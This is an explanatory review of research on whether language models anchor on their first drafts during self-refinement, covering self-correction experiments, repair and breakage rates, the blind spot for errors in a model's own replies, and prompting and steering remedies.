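# Anchoring in language-model self-refinement, and whether constraints stated in advance can prevent it

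## What does it mean for a model to anchor on its first draft?

A language model anchors on its first draft when its revision stays closer to that draft than the evidence available at the time of revision warrants. The draft is the first answer or plan the model produces for a task. Software now routinely has models revise their own essays, programs and plans, a practice researchers call self-refinement. Critics hold that a model doing this patches a flawed draft when it should discard it, and some researchers would rather state what the output must avoid before the model writes anything.

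### How a model writes and how it revises

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in its context, meaning all the text it can see, computes a probability for every possible next token, and adds one token to the end. That token becomes part of the context, so the model's earlier output influences its later output just as the user's question does. The model cannot go back and change a token. Li, Sun and Mu (2025) point out in *Closed-loop Long-horizon Robotic Planning via Equilibrium Sequence Modeling* that the early steps of a plan therefore cannot take account of later steps that do not exist yet. A second pass removes this limit, because the model has the whole draft in its context and can rewrite step one in light of step ten. But having the draft in context also means that a bad draft can shape the revision.

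Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave self-refinement its standard form. A single model works under three prompts. The first produces the draft. The second shows the model the task and the draft and asks for feedback, with worked examples that steer it towards naming a specific fault and a concrete change. The third asks for a revision. The loop stops after a set number of rounds (four at most in their experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. In symbols, each revision is

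yₜ₊₁ = M(p ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ f₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fₜ)

where M is the model, p the revision prompt, x the task, y₀ the draft, each later y a revision, each f a piece of feedback, and ‖ joins texts end to end. Madaan and colleagues kept this whole history in the prompt so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. It also keeps the flawed draft in view in every later round. With GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, but by 0.2 points at most in mathematics. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats Self-Refine as the canonical loop, and warns that a wrong assumption can survive several rounds while the surface of the answer improves.

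Agents do a looser version of self-refinement. An agent is a language model that works through a task in rounds, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) set the pattern in *ReAct*, using Google's PaLM-540B. The model writes a thought, then an action such as a Wikipedia search, then reads the resulting observation, and all three join the context for the next round. No one asks the model for a revision, but the plan in its first thought serves as a draft that it can change after each observation. Yao and colleagues found that a frequent failure specific to the method was the model repeating its earlier thoughts and actions without breaking out of the loop. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed ReAct's gains to the similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the test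 tasks, not to the mixing of thought with action.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) puts a second loop around such an agent. After each attempt, an evaluator scores the result. If the attempt failed, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and the agent starts the task again, with the reflection added to a memory that usually holds one to three of them. In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks this way. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it showed no improvement after four trials, and Shinn and colleagues concluded that Reflexion cannot solve tasks that demand a lot of diversity and exploration. In the programming version, the prompt also contains the failed program, so the model can still see its draft when it tries again.

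The source of the feedback matters. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines intrinsic self-correction as revision in which the model relies only on its own abilities. External feedback adds information from outside the model, such as a test result, a tool's output or a person's comment. Reflexion illustrates the difference. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60 per cent in a single attempt and 68 per cent with Reflexion's tests and reflections. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests but kept the reflections, it solved 52 per cent. The model had written the tests itself, but running them produced information it did not have.

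### Anchoring and three failures that resemble it

The term "anchoring" comes from psychology. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10, and 45 among those who saw 65. The wheel carried no information about the answer, so any influence it had was an error. A draft usually carries some information, so its influence isn't necessarily an error. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured something very close to draft anchoring in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They compare it to choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to favour an option because they have already chosen it.

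A model anchors on its first draft when it changes the draft less than the evidence warrants. That evidence may be in the context, or the model may be able to work it out for itself. If nine drafts in ten are right, a revision should usually leave the draft alone, so keeping a draft unchanged is not in itself anchoring.

A flawed draft can also survive for reasons other than anchoring. The model may miss the error. When Madaan and colleagues ran Self-Refine on mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback in 94 per cent of cases was that everything looked good. Models may also correct an error in the user's text but miss the same error in their own, which is called the blind spot. Or the model may detect that something is wrong but be unable to fix it. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failed refinements by hand. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33 per cent of them and proposed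 an unsuitable fix in 61 per cent, while the model misapplied good feedback in 6 per cent. The last group is the most obvious place to look for anchoring, but it contains only two cases, and a draft could distort the feedback just as easily as the revision.

In the third failure, the opposite of anchoring, the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 changed its answers to school mathematics problems, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Both this failure and anchoring lower accuracy, but a fix for one may worsen the other.

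### The arithmetic of a revision

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, separate the two kinds of change. They measure how often a model keeps an answer that was right and how often it corrects one that was wrong, and show that accuracy after revision is a weighted sum of the two rates. Rearranged, their equation gives

change in accuracy = P(wrong) × P(repaired | wrong) − P(right) × P(broken | right)

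where P(wrong) and P(right) are the shares of wrong and right drafts, and the bar means "given that the draft was". Take some invented numbers. A model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. On review it repairs 20 per cent of its 20 wrong answers, which gains four, and breaks 5 per cent of its 80 right ones, which loses four. Accuracy does not move, although the model is four times as likely to repair a given wrong answer as to break a given right one.

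Measured values follow the same pattern. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 Turbo repaired 23.9 per cent of its wrong answers and broke 3.2 per cent of its right ones. Its score still fell from 93.6 to 92.1 per cent, because it had so few wrong answers to repair. Llama3-8B-Instruct broke a larger share of its right answers, 8.3 per cent, but rose from 71.0 to 78.1 because it had more wrong answers and repaired 44.9 per cent of them. The equation also explains some flattering results from the early literature. Huang and colleagues showed that several loops had used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so no right answer could be broken and the equation's second term was zero. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent on GSM8K under that rule, but fell to 74.7 after two rounds of review without it.

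A low repair rate is not a measure of anchoring, although Yang and colleagues do label the outcome in which a wrong answer stays wrong "stubborn". The rate counts a change from one wrong answer to another as a failure to repair, even though the model has plainly not kept its draft answer. It also leaves out what the model could have done without the draft. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two models have the same repair rate because each repairs four of its 20 wrong answers. Each model then gets the same 20 questions afresh, without its draft. If the first model solves four, the draft had not lowered its score, and the other questions were just too hard. If the second solves twelve, seeing its draft had reduced the number it solved by eight.

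### What would show anchoring

A test for anchoring varies only the draft and keeps the task, model, instruction and evidence the same. If the final answer shifts towards whichever draft the model saw, and a flawed draft leads to a worse answer than no draft, the draft is the cause.

Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, two-option questions about the latitude of cities, then offered it advice from a fictitious second model and a chance to change its answer. In some conditions the prompt showed the first answer, and in others it showed "xx" instead. The model changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when the prompt showed its first answer and 32.5 per cent when the prompt hid it. They also compared the model's final confidence with that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which combines prior belief and new information by the rules of probability. When the advice was blank,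 the two matched almost perfectly if the first answer was hidden, but the model was overconfident by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 if it was visible. Seeing its earlier answer gave the model no new information about any city, so the extra confidence fits the definition of anchoring well.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) provides the closest evidence for programs. It gave three small Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, up to eight retries at each programming task they had failed. In one condition, the model received only the original task. In the other, it also received its failed program and a bare notice that the program was incorrect. When the failed program was included, 33 to 68 per cent of retries were near-identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14 per cent when it was not. A near-identical program is sometimes the right repair, since many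 bugs are one character long, but here the similarity did harm. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 68.8 per cent of all tasks with the failed program included and 74.9 per cent without it. Only the second condition told the model that it had failed, but this extra information should have improved its results.

Verma's results also show that one model can anchor about as strongly as another but lose less accuracy. Similarity between attempts rose by about the same amount in all three models, but the loss in accuracy shrank until it was not statistically significant at 7 billion parameters. Verma attributes this to stronger models writing better first attempts, since staying close to a nearly correct program does little harm.

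Both experiments compare results with and without the draft, but a complete test would also change its content. Kumaran and colleagues did this in a side experiment that asked the model to pick the even number out of two, a task it never gets wrong unaided. When they replaced its answer with the wrong one, the model changed it 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for its own correct answer. The model was therefore not blindly copying, but it still kept about a quarter of the planted errors, although that figure averages over trials with every kind of advice. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) varies who wrote the draft by having models revise their own answers, another model's or a person's.

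Other recent studies keep the draft fixed and vary something else, which shows why the rest of the set-up has to stay fixed when the draft is varied. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) tested five revision instructions on 11 models' first answers to yes-or-no questions. Mean accuracy fell under all five, and as the instructions urged the model more forcefully to switch, harmful changes increased more than helpful ones. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) varies accurate requests for correction.

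One result is evidence against a lasting effect of the first draft. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set Llama3-8B-Instruct's first answers by hand so that initial accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, then ran repeated rounds of review. Final accuracy converged to the same value from every starting point. In their model of the process, the distance from that value is multiplied each round by a factor α, the probability of a right answer after a right one minus the probability of a right answer after a wrong one. With the GSM8K rates from their earlier paper, α is about 0.47 for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 0.90 for Deepseek-7B-Chat. After five rounds, about 2 per cent of the initial distance would remain for Llama and 60 per cent for Deepseek. Because α also reflects differences in difficulty between questions, it overstates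 the draft's influence. Each round also showed the model only its latest answer, whereas Self-Refine keeps every draft in the prompt.

### Four moments at which to tackle an error

One way to address anchoring is to change the model's input before it writes a draft. A negative constraint states what an output, plan or action must not do or assume, and it counts as an up-front constraint when it is in the input before the draft. PPA-Plan, a planning method, uses this approach by starting from a list of likely pitfalls. Ordinary instructions can also help a good deal at this stage. One Self-Refine task was to write text containing 20 to 30 given words. The original prompt scored 44.0, and refinement raised that to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and refinement then lowered the score to 75.1. Up-front constraints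 act before there is a draft to anchor on, but whoever writes them has to foresee the error.

A model can catch and correct a mistake while it is still writing. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, use the term "generation-time correction" for methods that give feedback on intermediate reasoning steps. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models can recover from errors planted in their reasoning, even without special training as reasoners. Part of the draft is already in the context when the model makes such a correction, so the model could still anchor on it.

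After drafting but before acting, the model can review the whole draft. Self-Refine does this, and so does the inner loop of Li and colleagues' planner, which revises a plan under fixed feedback until the plan stops changing. A plan can stop changing while it is still wrong, so their training method pairs the settled plan with a correct one and teaches the model to move from the first to the second.

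After a model acts, as in ReAct and Reflexion, the environment provides evidence that self-review could not. However, Li and colleagues note that interacting with the environment is costly and may be impossible to undo. Reactive correction repairs a draft or action that already exists, so it must work against any influence the draft has on the model.

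## Do models keep flawed first answers when asked to review them?

Models often keep flawed first answers, but how often depends heavily on how easy the answer is to check. Most of the relevant experiments don't test how the model answers without seeing the draft, so the errors it keeps could be due to anchoring or to the question being too hard.

Huang and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in 2023. They prompted each model to answer a question, review its answer and write feedback, then answer again using that feedback, for at most two rounds of review. They tested GPT-3.5 on the 1,319 GSM8K problems and 1,221 questions from CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. To save money, they tested GPT-4 on a random 200 questions from each. They did not tell the models which answers were right. GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent after one round and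 to 89.0 after two, a net loss of 13 correct answers out of 200. The score of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0 to 36.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the request for feedback on Llama-2 and GPT-4 Turbo, and none improved the scores.

Later papers cite this experiment as evidence of anchoring. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7 per cent of GSM8K problems, but most of those answers were right, and the published numbers limit how many could have been wrong. By coincidence, 74.7 per cent of its final answers were also right. Both totals include the right answers it kept. The rest of the first total is wrong answers it kept, and the rest of the second is wrong answers it repaired, so it kept as many wrong answers as it repaired. Only 24.1 per cent of its first answers were wrong, so it kept at most half of the wrong ones.

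On CommonSenseQA, the model changed its answers more often, and its accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options look relevant enough that asking the model to review its answer can push it towards one of them. Overall, they concluded that models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. They did not attribute the errors to anchoring, and they could not have isolated its effect, because no model answered a second time under the same conditions without its draft.

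Newer open models give mixed results. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* found that revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. OLMo-3-7B seemed to keep all its answers on GSM8K, with the same 533 right before and after the review. The set-up asked for a verdict of KEEP or CHANGE, and the software recorded KEEP by default in 432 cases, which explains part of this result. However, the model explicitly chose KEEP 869 times, and since only 533 answers were right, at least 336 of those it kept were wrong.

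### Second thoughts inside a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a long trace of their working before giving a final answer, and they often keep reconsidering after first reaching an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this changes anything. They had another model, gpt-oss-120b, record every line of each trace that stated an answer or left only a trivial step to one, such as adding two known numbers. A separate program then judged whether each answer was right. They counted everything between one recorded answer and the next as a reflection. People checked 426 of the recorded answers and accepted about 94 per cent.

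Kang and colleagues studied eight open models of 7 to 685 billion parameters, collecting 3,427 traces from each on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90 per cent of reflections confirmed the previous answer. Usually, fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer.

The 90 per cent figure includes right answers that the model confirmed, and most first answers were right (61.5 to 89.1 per cent, depending on the model). The 2 per cent figure is a share of all reflections, not of wrong answers. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, stated an answer about seven times per trace on Math500, the easiest set, so 100 traces contain nearly 600 reflections. Its accuracy on that set rose from 92.2 per cent at the first answer to 97.4 per cent at the last. This improvement removed two-thirds of the errors but required only about five net corrections per 100 traces, or under 1 per cent of reflections.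 Some of the gain may be an artefact, since a first answer that the extractor misread would count as wrong.

Results were worse on harder problems. On AIME 2025, a contest for strong American school students, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's first answer was correct in 33.8 per cent of traces, and reflection raised its accuracy to only 35.4 per cent. The models also tended to reconsider less on the hard sets than on the easy ones, though ideally they would reconsider more.

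Kang and colleagues then tried to train models to correct themselves. They fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on traces that all ended in the right answer, and varied the share of traces that included a wrong answer corrected along the way. The chance that a right answer would follow a wrong one stayed between about 4 and 6 per cent, whatever the share. This low rate may not be due to anchoring, since the models solved only about 26 and 44 per cent of the problems overall and might not have done much better with a fresh attempt at the ones they got wrong. Training on traces with more reflections raised accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

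Other studies of traces also found that correction is rare in some models, though not in all. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers when it checked its work after answering, all of them for formatting. *AhaPro* (2026) compared models' first preferred answers with their final ones on rebus puzzles, in which pictures or symbols stand for words. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected 3 of 99 wrong answers and had no net gain. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong answers and changed 6 of 101 right answers to wrong ones.

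### New attempts with the old fault

A model can also abandon its draft and still repeat the mistake. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, looked for this in a task with many possible answers. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have a tempting wrong answer. In the standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a question already in the test.

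Three judge models scored the results. The model under test was then told which of its questions had failed, explained why, wrote itself some advice and tried again. The experiment therefore tested self-correction with external feedback, not intrinsic self-correction. The share of valid questions rose from 23.0 to 44.1 per cent. However, 85.4 per cent of the second attempts that failed did so in the same way as the first attempt.

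The 85.4 per cent match rate is about 11 points above chance, because a few kinds of failure were so common that random draws would have matched 74.7 per cent of the time. The draft may not account for all of that excess. The random draws pooled all eight models, and a model with a settled habit of copying known riddles would repeat that fault more often than the pooled rate even if it had never seen its first attempt. The case that Weatherhead and colleagues describe in detail seems to reflect a mistaken belief that could have the same effect. OpenAI's o4-mini picked a famous riddle about lily pads, wrongly reasoning that it was not part of the test, and after the failure picked it again with the same justification.

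The improvement was also close to what another attempt would bring without reflection. The published rates imply that reflection fixed about 27 per cent of failed questions, while first attempts succeeded 23 per cent of the time. When the models had to invent questions, the rates were 13 per cent after reflection and 17 per cent on first attempts. When they could use existing riddles from outside the test, the rates were 44 and 29 per cent. Simply asking the models to replace the failed questions, without giving advice, worked about as well as two of the three kinds of reflection.

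*Reflection or Re-Generation?* reached a similar view by giving people and models the same two-pass task with no feedback. On multiple-choice mathematics, people improved from 83 to 88 per cent on average. None of five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, improved by more than about half a point, and for four of them the second pass was statistically indistinguishable from answering afresh. When guessing the star ratings of film reviews, all five did worse on the second pass. The models revised more often than people did, but less precisely. These results do not fit well with strong anchoring on the draft, at least for short answers. In the rating task, the second answers seemed to drift towards the model's default ratings, although the paper does not rule out anchoring on the earlier text.

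### What a bad start costs

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote the opening of a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and compared its score with its score without the inserted opening. The other studies lack this comparison. The openings contained either rambling without content, a solution to an entirely different question, a solution to a slightly altered version of the right question, or an attempt at the right question with errors that led to a wrong answer. They mainly tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on problems in mathematics, science and programming.

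On their own, the models each averaged above 70 per cent. Every kind of bad opening lowered their scores, by as much as 92 per cent of the original score. Yet when prompted separately to judge whether a passage addressed the question, the large models identified irrelevant passages almost perfectly. They were much worse at identifying passages that were relevant but wrong.

The researchers read 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model after an irrelevant opening. In 28 of them, the model had continued with the wrong topic. In 29, it had rechecked its work at least once, but only a step within the line of reasoning it was already following. Larger models were more vulnerable to short irrelevant openings, with the smallest model scoring 1.3 times as high as the largest.

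Prompting the models to reconsider helped only partly. Telling them to look for mistakes changed scores by −5 to +2 points. Ending the inserted passage with "But wait, let me think again" worked better, adding 15 to 34 points when the passage was a complete solution that was wrong or answered the altered question. Even so, scores in those cases reached at most about half the unaided level.

This result fits the definition of anchoring better than any other in this section, because the models could solve many of these problems but the flawed text kept them from doing so. It may not apply directly to self-refinement, for two reasons. The inserted wrong solutions came from a weaker model of 1.5 billion parameters, not from the model being tested. The model also had to interrupt its own reasoning partway through, which may well be harder than reviewing a finished draft when asked.

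### Where self-review works

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got large gains from a model's own criticism, with no outside verifier. Their main test was Blocksworld, which requires a plan for rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. Gemini 1.5 Pro (October 2024 version) wrote a plan after seeing solved examples. A separate prompt then gave it the rules and the plan, and told it to go through the actions in order, check that each action's conditions held, and write out the resulting state. The process ended if the model judged the plan correct. Otherwise, the plan and critique went into the prompt for another attempt, for up to ten rounds.

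The table gives the percentage of problems solved. In the last column, a program that knows the rules replaced the model's own critique.

| Task | First plan | Own critique | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Logistics (parcels by truck and plane) | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
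| Mini-grid (a robot, rooms and keys) | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Mini-grid, hard | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

Gemini's score on the 3–5 block problems rose from 49.8 to 85.5 per cent, so it replaced at least 71 per cent of its wrong plans with right ones, even though every failed plan stayed in the prompt. A majority vote over five critiques raised the score to 89.3 per cent. On the same problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0 to 89.5 per cent and GPT-4o from 42.8 to 64.2, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B made no real progress on Blocksworld.

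The gain from self-critique depended mostly on the form of the critique. On 1,000 validation problems with three to seven blocks, the full procedure raised accuracy from 55.7 to 79.5 per cent. Bohnet and colleagues then removed the rules, the numbered steps and the instruction to verify each action, and asked the model only to check the plan by reasoning through it. Accuracy rose from 56.1 to only 57.5 per cent. This simpler version used 3.4 model calls per problem, compared with 6.1 for the full one. The minimum is two, one to plan and one to critique, so the loop was usually ending early because the model had approved its plan. Most of the flawed plans probably survived because the model failed to find the fault, not because it found the fault and kept the plan anyway. This supports Huang and colleagues' diagnosis, even though Bohnet and colleagues' main result seems to contradict theirs.

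The stopping rule matters too. Huang and colleagues asked the model to answer again after each review, which gave it more chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Bohnet and colleagues' loop stopped as soon as the model approved a plan, and the model very rarely rejected a correct plan, so few correct plans were sent back for revision. Bohnet and colleagues did not compare their loop with generating the same number of fresh plans and checking each with the same critique, so their study can't show whether seeing the failed plans helped or hindered the model.

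In one published trace, the model first patches a bad plan and then replaces it. The first plan fails at step nine, where the hand tries to pick up a block with others on top of it. The second plan keeps the eight earlier steps and inserts two moves before the failing one, but the first of these fails for the same reason. The third plan drops the faulty middle and reaches the goal in six steps, but then continues with an unnecessary, illegal move. The model replaces that move with a legal but equally unnecessary one, then accepts the plan in its critique.

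Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, directly tested whether ease of checking explains results like these. One task was SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Another was a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test on which a model has little to check its answer against. The repair and breakage rates below are calculated from their counts.

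| Model | SAT: wrong answers repaired | SAT: right answers broken | Exam: wrong answers repaired | Exam: right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 on SAT, 2.5 on the exam) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

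Every model except Gemini Pro changed most of its right answers on the exam, although it had kept almost all of them on SAT. Many of the answers changed were probably lucky guesses, since those four models initially got under 17 per cent right. All five still improved slightly on the exam because they had so many wrong answers to correct. On a broader reasoning benchmark, the gains from review were also larger on the parts where two judge models rated the answers easier to check.

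Models can change their first answers too readily as well as keep them too often. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on review in about 99 per cent of turns, and its score fell.

### Models released in 2026

Recent models do change their first answers on review, and the strongest tend to change them for the better. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 58 problems. For each problem, the model chose among four designs for a computer system, using a simulator with a deliberate flaw. On half of the problems, the flaw made the simulator recommend the wrong design. On the rest, it distorted the predictions but left the recommendation correct. The model then received a second request, with no new evidence, to review its choice and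 name any flaw that mattered.

The strongest models sometimes rejected a sound recommendation at first, and the review helped them correct this. In several other models, the review introduced new errors. Often it shifted the balance between a model's accuracy on sound recommendations and on unsound ones more than it raised overall accuracy. Some of the gain may come from a hint, because the second request mentioned flaws in the simulator and the first did not.

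Models also differed in *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical observations. On a second pass, Claude Opus 4.7 corrected errors without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and its score reached 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 also corrected errors, but it made some right answers wrong. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash changed none of its classifications, yet rated its answers higher the second time.

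None of these tests had a model start again without its draft. That comparison matters more as models improve, because their remaining errors are harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a study by Li that found weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose errors were deeper. A strong model could therefore keep a larger share of its wrong answers than a weak one without being more anchored to its drafts.

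Agents that can run programs can test their work as well as judge it, but they also let many flawed solutions through. The ten agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) checked their work in over 99 per cent of cases and gained 25 points on average between their first complete solution and their last, but they missed many errors and repaired only about half of those they detected. A check doesn't help if it contains the same mistake as the work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed submissions by agents writing engineering simulations. In 71 of them, the agent's reference calculation shared an error or an untested assumption with the code it was checking.

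## Can models not see their errors, or do they fail to act on them?

Both happen. When researchers plant an error that a model can fix, the model often corrects it in the user's message but leaves it in its own reply. When small models make the errors themselves, they usually miss them even if the text appears to come from the user.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models correct the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, and the model replies. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and the model continues a reply that already begins with the wrong answer. In the simplest example, the wrong answer is that 1 + 1 makes 3. The model objects when this error is in the user's message, but ends its turn without comment when the error is in its own reply. The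 model didn't write the error in either condition, but the context is its only record of what it has written, so planted text can pass for its own.

The blind spot is the proportion of its accuracy that a model loses when the error moves from the user's message to its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − P(right | error in the model's reply) ÷ P(right | error in the user's message)

Here P(right | …) is the share of cases in which the model ends with the correct answer. If, to use invented numbers, a model does so in 80 of 100 cases when the error is in the user's message and in 20 of 100 when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75 per cent. Because the measure is a proportion, models with very different accuracy can have the same blind spot. On the hardest of Tsui's three test sets, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B both had a blind spot of 89 per cent. Qwen's accuracy was 75.4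 per cent when the error was in the user's message and 8.3 per cent when it was in its own reply. Llama's fell only from 18.1 to 2.0 per cent, because it could rarely fix the errors in either place.

The first test set, SCLI5, has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or reversed. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 changed one step in each so that the answer came out wrong. PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions, which are more complex and contain real errors by language models. The table gives the average percentage of correct final answers for 14 open models that do not write a reasoning trace first. The last column gives the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

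| Test set | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Model's reply plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across the models and test sets, but individual models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6 per cent of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4 per cent. Four of the models had an average blind spot of 62.8 per cent on puzzles about logical order and shuffled objects.

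Tsui could test only two closed models, both from Anthropic, because most do not let outsiders write the start of a reply. The average blind spot was 52.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 did worst on the easiest questions. It could plainly answer them, since it corrected 99.7 per cent of the user's errors, but it corrected only 42.7 per cent of the errors in its own reply.

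These figures describe a model that is still writing, has not been asked to check its work, and can end its turn. Self-refinement gives the model a new turn and an explicit request to look for faults, so the blind spot could be smaller there.

### Training on corrections

Tsui's explanation is that ordinary training data rarely shows anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. People write polished example answers for models, and raters prefer polished answers. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm", in several fine-tuning datasets. The median example contained none in five ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning traces. The comparison is rough, since reasoning traces are far longer and "but" has many other uses.

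A training experiment provides better evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces, over 98 per cent of them about subjects other than mathematics. The model's blind spot shrank by 76.0 per cent on average. On GSM8K-SC, it corrected 36.3 per cent of the errors in its own reply, up from 1.9 per cent. Part of the average reduction occurred because the model became worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three sets. If it had kept its earlier accuracy on those two sets, its remaining blind spot would have been 44 per cent instead of 35 on GSM8K-SC, and 22 per cent instead of 9 on SCLI5.

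The experiment shows that correction traces can reduce the blind spot, but not that their absence caused it, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. The result also seems to conflict with that of Kang and colleagues, who found that including corrections in more of the training traces did not make models more likely to reach a right answer after a wrong one. But Kang and colleagues counted the models' own errors, many on problems the models could not solve, while Tsui planted errors, most of which the models could correct.

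Reasoning models, which train on many such traces or learn by trial and error with feedback on their answers, had small blind spots and sometimes negative ones. Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without a reasoning trace, overcame 4.5 per cent of the errors in its own reply without a trace and 89.4 per cent with one. The same weights produced both results, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the failures.

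### What "Wait" does

Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. All three words both signal doubt and keep the model from ending its turn on the wrong answer. Testing a neutral word in the same place would show how much of the gain comes from making the model continue writing.

The test used only wrong drafts, so it doesn't show whether "Wait" harms correct ones. If most drafts are correct, any such harm could outweigh the repairs.

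### Is it the author or the turn?

Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its internal state. Tsui recorded the state at the last token of the error, both when the error was in the user's message and when it was in the model's own reply, and averaged the difference. This average gives a direction from user errors to the model's own errors. Tsui then shifted the state in the opposite direction while the model processed an error in its own reply.

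At the strongest setting, steering raised the share of correct answers on GSM8K-SC from 1.9 to 31.4 per cent in Llama and from 19.0 to 60.8 per cent in Qwen. A push of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect. The direction also worked on PRM800K-SC, although Tsui had computed it from GSM8K-SC alone. Still, steering closed only about half of the gap in Llama and three-fifths in Qwen, and pushing too hard could undo some of the benefit. "Wait" hardly moved the state along this direction, so it seems to work in a different way.

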